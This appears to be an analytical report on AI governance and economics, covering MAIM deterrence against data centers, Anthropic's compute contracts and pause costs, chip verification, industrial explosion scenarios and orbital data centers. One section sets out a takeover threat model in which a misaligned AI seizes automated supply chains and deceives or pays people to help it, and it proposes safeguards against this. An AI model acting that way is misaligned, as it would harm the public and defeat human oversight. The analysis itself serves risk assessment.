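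Companies that build their own power plants for data centers may unintentionally make their sites easier to attack without widespread harm. Entergy's gas plants in Louisiana will be connected to a grid that also serves homes and hospitals, so attacking them would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI. Destroying a generator that serves only one data center would do much less damage elsewhere.

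Critics object that an attack might not work. The 60 or so largest sites hold only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and a company can keep copies of a model's weights in many places. Destroying a campus might delay a project by months without removing the knowledge needed to continue. That delay may be enough for deterrence, since a country that expects to lose its lead has less reason to race. But a few months' delay is a small gain for the risk of war with a nuclear power.

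Rivals would also have trouble knowing when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack everyone can see, while MAIM requires a country to act before its rival succeeds. A major advance could come from new software on existing chips, with no new building for a satellite to photograph. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. If intelligence agencies would detect a real case 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, the chance that any given alarm is real is

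(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

Seven in ten alarms would be false. If verification cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, only about 19% of alarms would be false. Better verification could prevent a mistaken attack even if the countries never agreed to a pause.

The most difficult objection is that countries have good reasons to make their sites harder to attack, whether by putting them underground, spreading them out or securing them to RAND's SL5 level. Hendrycks and colleagues are in effect asking governments to leave their most valuable projects somewhat exposed. A government might accept this as part of an agreement that also restrained its rivals, but is unlikely to do so alone.

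### Which of Anthropic's commitments bind?

Even if countries could verify a pause, companies would still have bills to pay. In its November 2, 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A version filed eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. About half is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

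These commitments are not equally firm. The following table gives some of the largest.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | If Microsoft does the same, or in part if it fails to deliver capacity |
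| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after early 2027 |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the terms. Under the first three contracts, Anthropic owes $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. The suppliers still have to deliver the capacity before they collect the money (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Leaving the SpaceX contracts would help most quickly, because they will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

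Other commitments may end without any decision by Anthropic. According to the filing, $213.8 billion, a little under a quarter of the total, is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as the supplier finding a site or a loan. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure its building lease. But only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*).

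### How fixed payments make slowing down expensive

Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on computing and earn $14 billion by selling the resulting product. If it can cancel the computing, a pause costs it $4 billion in lost profit. If a contract obliges it to pay for the computing anyway, a pause costs it the full $14 billion in revenue, more than three times as much, even though the product's value hasn't changed.

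Anthropic's customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. The company says it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year. Its bills due in the twelve months after September total $70.7 billion. If a pause held revenue at the third-quarter level, those bills would exceed it even before Anthropic paid its staff. Cape Fear Advisors projects revenue over the same twelve months of about $82 billion if growth continues to slow and $194 billion if growth stays at the third quarter's rate.

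Slowing down could also cut off financing. According to Zinner, Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more, available as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google has offered up to $20 billion on conditions that include revenue targets. Both companies sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, so they would have several reasons to oppose a long pause.

The pressure could come at a bad time. According to the November filing, Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress made dramatically faster by AI. If that progress made people want a pause, the largest bills would not yet have come due.

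Despite these figures, Anthropic may still be able to afford a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that the company has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at the coming year's rate. It could also keep selling its existing models and use chips freed from training to serve more customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company plans its commitments around a scenario where demand is much lower than it expects.

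A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor with a better model, but if its competitors pause too, those customers have no better model to switch to. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does. The Southern railroads faced a similar problem before they changed gauge together in 1886.

### Contracts can change

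Companies can rewrite large contracts within months. In June 2026, SpaceX described its agreement with Anthropic as costing $1.25 billion a month, with either side able to give notice from about August. By October, the price at full delivery was about $3.1 billion a month and the earliest notice date had moved to January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*). These changes made the deal larger and longer, whereas a pause would require companies to shrink or shorten their deals.

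Companies have also reduced their commitments. Meta ended its construction contract in Odense after work had begun, and in February 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity. Both companies kept building elsewhere, so these cases show that a company can change its plans but not that a whole industry can stop.

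American gas pipeline companies in the 1980s are a closer comparison. They had signed "take-or-pay" contracts, which required them to pay for gas even if they didn't take it. When demand fell across the industry, they could not sell the gas or afford the payments. They settled most of the gas producers' claims for a small fraction of their value, and regulators let them pass some of the cost on to customers. Even very large fixed bills can therefore shrink when a whole industry can't pay them, though in this case that took years of negotiation and lawsuits.

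Cloud companies would have a similar reason to compromise in a long pause, because a bankrupt customer pays very little. But they have also borrowed to build data centers, and could not easily rent the idle chips to someone else if the pause applied to everyone. An agreement could set out in advance how to divide the losses. Without one, a law against large training runs might not release customers from their payments, since they could still use the chips for other work.

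Contracts that are easy to leave also cost more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices it describes as significantly higher than those in its long contracts. Suppose a year of computing costs $10 billion under a fixed contract, or $13 billion under one that can be cancelled before the year starts. If there is a 10% chance of a pause, the flexible contract costs 0.9 × $13 billion = $11.7 billion on average, which is still more than the fixed one. The flexible contract is cheaper only if the chance of a pause is above about 23%. Choosing the fixed contract can therefore make sense for a company even if it makes a pause harder for everyone.

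### Paying now for features that may never be used

Governments have a similar choice about chips. They can require verification features now or wait to see whether they need them. The value of keeping a choice open in this way is called *option value*, and a two-period example shows what it depends on.

The figures in this example are invented. In the first period, manufacturers make 25 million AI chips. Adding verification features costs $100 per chip, or $2.5 billion in total. In the second period, governments learn whether they need a pause. There is a 10% chance that they need one and can agree to it if they can check compliance. In that case, a pause that starts immediately is worth $200 billion to the world. If the chips lack the features, adding verification equipment costs $1,000 per chip, or $25 billion in total, and the delay reduces the pause's benefit by $75 billion.

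| Decision in the first period | No pause (90%) | Pause (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the features | –$2.5 billion | $197.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Wait, and retrofit if necessary | $0 | $100 billion | $10 billion |

Including the features is worth $7.5 billion more on average than leaving them out, even with a 90% chance that nobody will use them. They are worth buying if the chance of a pause is above 2.5%.

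The result depends mainly on how difficult the retrofit would be. If a free software update could do the same job immediately, governments should wait and keep the $2.5 billion. Such an update may work for location checks on chips that already have a protected key. It is much less likely to replace a secure enclosure or a processor that has to sit between the chip and its connections, so governments should decide on those features early.

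The features might also fail. If there is a 50% chance that they still resist attackers when governments need them, the advantage of including them over waiting falls from $7.5 billion to $2.5 billion. A flaw that gave someone control of the chips would be worse. If the features created a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and governments would do better to leave them out.

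Waiting for better designs makes sense if they are likely soon, but it increases the number of chips without the features. At the growth rate used earlier, waiting two years from the start of 2027 would raise that number from 40 million H100-equivalents to 259 million. The features add only $100 to a chip that can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but buyers are unlikely to choose them voluntarily because the benefit goes to everyone, and a company that buys them makes it easier for a government to stop its work.

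## Automated factories and supply chains

People still do most of the physical work that AI depends on. They mine copper, install equipment in chip factories, wire substations and repair whatever breaks. If AI-controlled machines could do all this, they could also build more of themselves, and the world's stock of industrial equipment could grow much faster. An intermediate AI system might then leave behind a whole supply chain that runs without people.

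### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages in which this could happen. They call it a rough research note, and its numbers are order-of-magnitude guesses.

1. **AI directs human workers.** People carry cameras and microphones, and an AI system plans the work and advises each person on what to do next. Better individual work might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers who move to manual jobs might double it again. Davidson and Hadshar round the result to a tenfold increase.
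2. **Robots replace the workers.** Machines do every step, including making more machines. The number of robots might double in about a year at first.
3. **Very small machines take over production.** Smaller things are faster to build, so these machines might double in days or weeks. The evidence is biological: fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

The first stage could come soonest because it mainly needs better software. The third is the most speculative because organisms that copy themselves, such as fruit flies, can't build industrial infrastructure such as power stations.

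Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage by comparing the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and machinery. For American manufacturers in 2022, the first was about half the second. A factory that made only factory equipment would therefore need about two years to reproduce itself. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

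### What input-output tables show

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a more detailed estimate from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described this way can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

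In an invented economy with two industries, each machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in a machine works builds two new machines a year. Every new machine takes 5 tonnes of steel. If there are 100 machines, the best split is 50 in each industry, because the steelworks then makes 500 tonnes, exactly enough for the 100 machines that the machine works can build. Any other split wastes either steel or machine-building capacity. New machines start working as soon as they are finished, so the stock grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about eight months.

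Binder's calculation does the same for the whole American economy, with robots and computers in place of workers.

| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Production methods of 2017, everything reinvested, short building delays | 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week factories run |
| Half of output reinvested | About 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to two years than one |
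| Production methods chosen again for cheap robot labor, everything reinvested | Four to eight months |

The cost of robots hardly slows this down. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. Doubling the number of factories would also be pointless without enough workers to run them.

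The last row of the table depends on changes that companies have no reason to make yet. Wages are high now, so companies buy expensive machines to save labor. If robot labor were nearly free, they could do without offices and driver's cabs and go back to some older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needs far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, so it could be the better design again. The four-to-eight-month figure is less certain than the others because it relies partly on guesses about how cheaply engineers could redesign equipment.

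### The first few years

The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast immediately. Binder also models the changeover, assuming that AI can already do all the work. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Machinery output can double in months because the industry is small compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and each new power station needs a lot of equipment.

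Construction also takes time. Suppose existing equipment produces new equipment at a rate *a*, and each new item starts working *L* years after someone commits the materials. What enters service today was begun *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(-gL). The growth rate *g* therefore has to satisfy

g = a × e^(-gL).

The table gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets.

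| Building delay | a = 1 per year | a = 2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 (8 months) | 2.00 (4 months) |
| Half a year | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.13 (7 months) |
| Two years | 0.43 (20 months) | 0.60 (14 months) |

Equipment that is twice as productive doubles the growth rate if there is no delay, but raises it by only about 40% if there is a two-year delay. Time spent waiting for permits has the same effect as time spent on construction.

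### Why old equipment might matter less

Companies in a fast-growing economy would favor cheap, disposable infrastructure, as Binder argues in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Suppose a company can buy a machine that costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, or one that costs $40,000, does the same work and lasts five. At 5% interest, the durable machine costs about $6,500 a year and the cheap one about $9,200, so the company buys the durable one. If money invested elsewhere doubles every year, the interest rate is effectively 100%. The durable machine then costs about $100,000 a year and the cheap one about $41,000.

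Much of what an industrial explosion produced would therefore wear out quickly, and later AI systems would have less old equipment to work around. But engineers can't make foundations or power cables much flimsier, and land and legal rights don't wear out. Companies would also have no reason to build disposable factories until growth was already fast, so the factories they built in the first years could be as durable as today's.

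The starting mix of industries also matters less than one might expect. Suppose the two-industry economy begins with 90 machines in the steelworks and 10 in the machine works. Its owners put every new machine into the machine works until each industry has 90, which takes about 13 months. After that, the economy grows at the same rate as one that was evenly divided from the start.

However, it is still smaller after those 13 months, with 180 machines compared with 300 in the evenly divided economy. Both now grow at the same rate, so the smaller one stays about six months behind for as long as that rate lasts.

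Reusing existing buildings and machines would not speed up the changeover much. Even if a planner could dismantle old equipment and reuse nearly all the parts, electricity generation would double only a few months sooner. Most old equipment is already making things people need, and much of the remaining stock is housing and other property that is of little use for building factories. A later AI system would therefore gain little from dismantling what it inherited.

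### What an early start is worth

If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, as Binder points out. Whether the gap then grows, shrinks or stays the same depends on who owns the first factories and how easily others can copy them.

The company with the best AI may not own those factories. Davidson suggests in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that much of the early production would happen where factories and workers already are. An American AI system might direct German workers to build robots in a German plant. Those robots would build the next ones, probably also in Germany, and this pattern could continue through many generations of machines.

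Who profits from an automated factory in Germany depends on competition among AI companies, not just on where the factory is. If one company has the only AI system that can run the plant, it can charge the owner most of the profit, and perhaps buy the plant later. If several AI companies compete for the work, the German owner keeps more. Existing factories could therefore give countries without leading AI companies a valuable share of the new economy, if they still own the factories when AI can run them.

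An early lead could also grow. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy of size 1 grows at 5% a year and one of size 2 at 10%. The larger economy would be three times the size of the smaller after five years and eleven times the size after nine. Growth like this can't continue forever, because the formula soon gives infinite output, but it could last long enough to leave most of the world's industry in one place.

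Davidson considers several objections to this. Countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc, so a leader with less than half of world output, such as the United States with about a quarter, could not outgrow the others if they traded among themselves. No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that cut off trade would also hurt itself. Davidson takes most seriously the objection that followers can copy a leader by learning from its products, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Preventing this would take a large, coordinated government effort.

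Copying can be very slow, though. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* gives the example of Mali, where income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually arrived there.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, simulates competition between two blocs thousands of times under different assumptions. The early lead fades in about 20% of the runs. After twenty years, the leader's income is at least a hundred times the follower's in 39 to 62% of the runs, depending mainly on how long the initial lead lasts.

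These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. One parameter determines whether a lead in AI technology is self-reinforcing, and Sytsma draws it from a range of –0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Positive values make the lead self-reinforcing, so the choice of range means that about 62% of the runs have a self-reinforcing lead. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps.

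The simulations are more informative about when a follower can still respond. In one test, once the leader is five times richer, the follower restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows its technology. Strong restrictions prevent 93% of the hundredfold gaps that come from ordinary reinvestment, but only 12% of those that arise when AI technology improves itself. A lead based on factories may therefore be easier to reverse than one based on better AI.

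Electricity could matter more than factories at the start. If the electricity supply takes four years to double while machinery takes months, whoever already has power stations and grid connections will have the power everyone else is waiting for. They could use those four years to gain a permanent lead in something else, as in MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity.

### Objections to explosive growth

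Other estimates of AI's effect are far smaller. A growth model from RAND suggests that AI agents could make the economy grow about 3.8 percentage points faster up to 2045, whereas output that doubles every year grows by 100%. Most of the disagreement is over whether AI will automate nearly all work, which Binder's calculation assumes. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weigh nine counterarguments and find most unlikely to be decisive, but think high confidence is unwarranted.

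**Some tasks may resist automation.** Binder replies that a few such tasks would not limit production at first. If people still have to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can switch to it, and production can grow twentyfold before workers run short. This estimate assumes that people can move to where the work is. In a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that the remaining tasks would be scattered across the world. Someone who frees a jammed machine at a mine in Chile, for example, has to be in Chile. If only half of the freed workers can move, production can grow only about tenfold.

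**Chip factories may take too long to expand.** In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Lee adds that much of what its engineers know has never been written down. He thinks other people might need decades to restart the factories if everyone in the industry disappeared. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable systems could learn by trial and error. Chips are also a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build many chip factories at once, but spending more wouldn't necessarily shorten the years it takes to get the first ones working well.

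**Demand may eventually limit growth in physical output.** Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, so ordinary demand could absorb the first three doublings. Growth beyond that might depend on something like an arms race.

**Governments may forbid automated factories.** Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because the factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and that place would soon be much richer. This argument is strong for factories in general but weaker for the most advanced chips, which so few companies can make that a handful of governments could restrict the supply. The methods for verifying a pause in AI training might also help enforce such restrictions.

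### How many robots are there?

Robot production is still tiny compared with what these scenarios require. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate 2025 production as follows:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
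| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Production of humanoid robots is growing fast from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Production would have to double more than nine times to reach 10 million a year.

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. The first shortage would be of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The entire world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in Western countries. With human engineers in charge, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 looks clearly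 achievable, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible.

A country that still has car plants could start making humanoid robots sooner than one that has closed them. Ford converted a large plant in Louisville to electric cars in eight to ten months, much less time than it takes to build a new factory in the West. Humanoid robots use many of the same kinds of parts as cars, and a robot factory needs about the same floor space per unit as a car factory.

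It is less clear how soon robots will be useful enough to create this demand. If a humanoid robot in a car factory picked and packed 96% of parts correctly, it would fail 40 times in a shift of 1,000 parts, and someone would have to deal with each failure.

Cotra thinks robots are mainly held back by poor control, which AI progress should fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, because they lack the sensitivity of human hands and need frequent repairs. Cotra gives better than even odds that within ten years AI systems, with their robots and factories, could keep growing without any human help. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

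### When owners no longer need workers

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones for automating an industry. At present, the output of any major industry would fall to zero if everyone in it stopped working. An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines can produce something, however badly, without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

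These milestones matter because people can refuse to work. Suppose a supply chain produces $1 billion of goods a day and all its workers go on strike. Today the owner would lose all of that output and have to negotiate. If the machines can produce a tenth of normal output without workers, the owner still loses $900 million a day. If they can produce 95%, the loss is $50 million a day, and the owner may decide to wait. Workers therefore lose bargaining power gradually, and may lose most of it after the adequacy milestone.

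Binder argues that rulers have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could make every state resemble one funded by oil. An automated economy could fund the government and build its weapons without the population's help. But oil wealth doesn't always make governments less responsive to citizens. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when its government stops relying on its people for income may matter a lot.

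Work can be valuable without giving workers much leverage over the supply chain. People would miss singers and childminders if they all went on strike, but the power stations would keep running. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a personal essay also about this loss of power, raises the objection that people have always found new jobs when machines took the old ones. They might do so again and be well paid, without gaining much leverage.

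In the intermediate stage, where AI directs human workers, the system still depends on people, so they can still refuse. But someone who follows instructions through an earpiece needs little training, so the owner can replace them more easily than an experienced engineer. A small workforce is also much easier to pay off or threaten than a large one. Cotra finds it plausible that a largely automated AI economy could get by with thousands of people, while Lee expects it to need tens of millions.

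### Could a later AI system take over what it finds?

An AI system that acted against people's wishes might not have to build any of this itself. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a system could "piggyback on human infrastructure" by running on existing computers, taking control of existing industrial machines, and using existing robots to build better robot factories until it no longer needed people.

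The argument is weakest for the infrastructure of 2026. An AI system that took control of a factory's computers couldn't keep the factory running by itself, because people still bring materials, replace worn parts and fix unexpected faults. There are far too few capable robots to do this work instead. The system could pay people to help or deceive them into helping, but it would then depend on them for years, and they might find out what it was doing.

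The argument becomes much stronger if an intermediate system has already automated the supply chain. The robots would already exist, and what experienced engineers now know would be in software that a later system could read. The later system would mainly have to take control of the supply chain, which is a security problem rather than an industrial one. Even a well-behaved intermediate system could therefore leave behind infrastructure that makes a badly behaved successor more dangerous.

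People could make a takeover harder by running factories on separate control systems, keeping enough trained staff to operate essential services, and requiring a person to approve each new factory. The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much approval would slow growth. If *a* is 1 and building takes half a year, an extra month of review for everything built reduces the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.67 and lengthens the doubling time by about half a month. That small slowdown is worth accepting for a chance to stop a mistake. But a rival that skipped the review would have an economy about a third larger after ten years, so each country would want some assurance that the others were also doing the review.

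## Orbits and star systems: resources that go to whoever arrives first

A country that starts late can still build factories, robots and power stations as its economy grows, but it can't build more orbits around Earth or more stars. If orbits or stars become valuable, whoever arrives first could gain something that later growth can't reproduce.

Companies are already applying for the orbits. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use by American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers. At the time, 16,910 satellites were in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) gives the size of the proposed satellites as 70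 to 75 meters.

The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on November 25, though it deferred part of the application. Nine companies have similar plans, and SpaceX is the only American one with approval so far (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). SpaceX doesn't have to operate any of the satellites until November 2033. It is still building on the ground, where Musk says it could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2027 (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute*, 2026).

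Google announced its version, a research effort called Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. It planned to launch two prototype satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. In a full system, lasers would link satellites carrying Google's TPUs. One design has 81 satellites flying within a kilometer of a central point.

### The engineering case for orbit

The main attraction of orbit is sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is almost never in shadow, and sunlight above the atmosphere is about 1.36 times as strong as the best on the ground. Since solar panels in the southern United States average a quarter of their maximum output, a panel in orbit would produce about five times as much energy as one there.

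Removing heat is harder. There is no air or water in orbit to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from panels. At 60°C, a panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of about 1.25 kilowatts per square meter. One of Nvidia's 225 kW racks would therefore need about 180 square meters of radiator, as well as roughly 660 square meters of solar panels. These areas are large but physically possible.

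Launch costs are the main economic obstacle. Suppose a satellite weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing, which is optimistic, and lasts five years. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly today's price on a large rocket, the launch costs $3,000 per kilowatt for each year of use. At $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s, it costs $400. Electricity for a data center on the ground costs about $1,000 per kilowatt a year.

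However, electricity is only about an eighth of the yearly cost of an AI campus, so even free power would save little. Avoiding grid connections, land purchases and hostile voters may be worth more to an AI company.

Critics also point out that nobody can easily repair or upgrade a satellite. Radiation damages electronics, although Google found that its chips survived more than the dose it expects over five years. A building on the ground can hold several generations of chips, one after another, but a satellite's chips, power supply and cooling system all burn up together when it reenters the atmosphere. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day, to keep a million in service. Later AI systems would inherit very little of the original equipment, though they might still inherit the rockets, the licenses and any wreckage.

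### Who is allowed to use an orbit?

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can claim territory in space, but governments and companies can use orbits. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps a register of satellite frequencies, and countries file for frequencies on behalf of their operators. An operator whose country files later generally has to avoid interfering with operators already on file.

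Location matters most for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and so need separate positions around a single ring. In the United States, an operator has five years to launch one. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the FCC kept this deadline in its 2026 reform of satellite licensing because the agency feared that removing it would tie up orbital positions.

For lower orbits, the new rules let companies either enter an annual "processing round" for a frequency band or apply outside it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)*. Companies in the same round share the band as equals and have priority over those in later rounds.

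| | In a processing round | Outside one |
|---|---|---|
| Priority over later systems | Yes | No |
| Bond | $10 million, falling as satellites go up | None |
| First satellite | No separate deadline | 7 years |
| A tenth of the satellites | No separate deadline | 9 years |
| Half | 6 years | 12 years |
| All | 9 years | 14 years |

These rules are meant to stop companies from obtaining rights only to keep others out. A $10 million bond is small for a system that costs billions, so losing priority is probably the more serious penalty. Under the old rules, a company that missed the six-year deadline generally could not launch more satellites. It can now keep launching, but it moves to the processing round for the year in which it missed the deadline, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)*.

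Amazon had to deploy 1,616 of its internet satellites by July 30, 2026, and was far behind. *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026) reports that the FCC waived the deadline but removed Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028, so the company kept the right to build but lost part of the advantage of having applied early.

SpaceX asked the FCC to exempt Starmind from deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC instead applied the longer schedule, which requires 100,000 satellites by November 2035 and the rest by November 2040. Starmind will communicate mainly by laser. Its backup radio links get no priority and must not interfere with anyone else's.

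SpaceX still has an advantage over a newcomer. Starmind's lasers will connect to its existing Starlink satellites, which will pass the data to the ground using radio licenses SpaceX already has. A rival without such a network has to build one or pay someone else to carry its data.

### What later satellites have to work around

SpaceX says it has never claimed exclusive use of an orbit. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company calculates that Starmind would occupy 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometers. The figure includes a tube one kilometer wide along every orbit, and the arithmetic is correct.

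But the sunniest orbits are a small part of the volume of space, so that volume is a poor measure of how much room is left. In SpaceX's sample layout, half of the satellites share just 44 rings that keep a nearly constant angle to the Sun. Some of these rings hold 11,131 satellites each, spaced about four kilometers apart, so one would pass any given point about every half second. A later company that wanted constant sunlight would have to coordinate closely with SpaceX, go higher or accept some time in shadow. The FCC has so far approved Starmind only up to 1,002 kilometers, which leaves the higher orbits less crowded.

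Amazon says Starmind would be a "wall of satellites" that interferes with other companies' launches. SpaceX replies that it has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without significantly limiting launch times, and that Amazon itself once asked the FCC to keep Starlink below Amazon's orbits. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. SpaceX's record is evidence of competence, but Starmind would be about a hundred times larger than Starlink.

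Dead satellites could constrain later operators for much longer than working ones. Below about 600 kilometers, drag from the thin air usually brings debris down within several years. At 800 kilometers this can take centuries, and above 1,000 kilometers a thousand years or more. SpaceX reports having only one inactive satellite in orbit, but most of its satellites have flown low enough that failed ones fall fairly soon. If 1% of a million satellites failed near 1,000 kilometers, 10,000 uncontrolled objects would stay there for many generations.

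Some of the people affected had little influence on the decision. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and pointed out that no other licensing agency can consider the harm to astronomy.

### The argument about star systems

Satellites eventually fall out of orbit or stop working, and regulators can change the rules. William MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a much more permanent possibility. The argument's three premises depend on different kinds of evidence.

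1. Sending machines to other stars becomes feasible soon after rapid industrial growth. The energy requirement is a matter of physics, but the machines are conjecture.
2. A star system is much easier to defend than to conquer. This is conjecture about the weapons of a far more advanced civilization.
3. The first allocation therefore persists. This depends on the second premise, and also on how settlers behave and what laws they live under.

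If all three are true, a fairly short period could determine who controls nearly all the resources people can ever reach. MacAskill considers several ways to divide them. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins would get the most. An auction would favor whoever was richest at the time. A planned allocation might be fairer, but a mistake in the plan could also become permanent.

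### Could anyone reach the stars that soon?

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimate the resources needed to send self-copying machines to other galaxies. In their scenario, robots take apart the planet Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up and finishes in about three decades. Launching probes to every galaxy within reach would then take about six hours of the Sun's energy, which gives the paper its title. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies, and at 99% about 4 billion.

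A simpler calculation for our own galaxy gives a similar answer. Suppose someone sends a one-tonne probe to each of 100 billion stars at 80% of the speed of light. The energy of motion for a mass *m* is

(γ – 1) × mc²,

where c is the speed of light and γ is about 1.67 at that speed. Each probe needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ joules, which is five weeks of the world's current energy use. All 100 billion need 6 × 10³⁰ joules, or a little over four hours of the Sun's output. Losses in the launch system would add to this.

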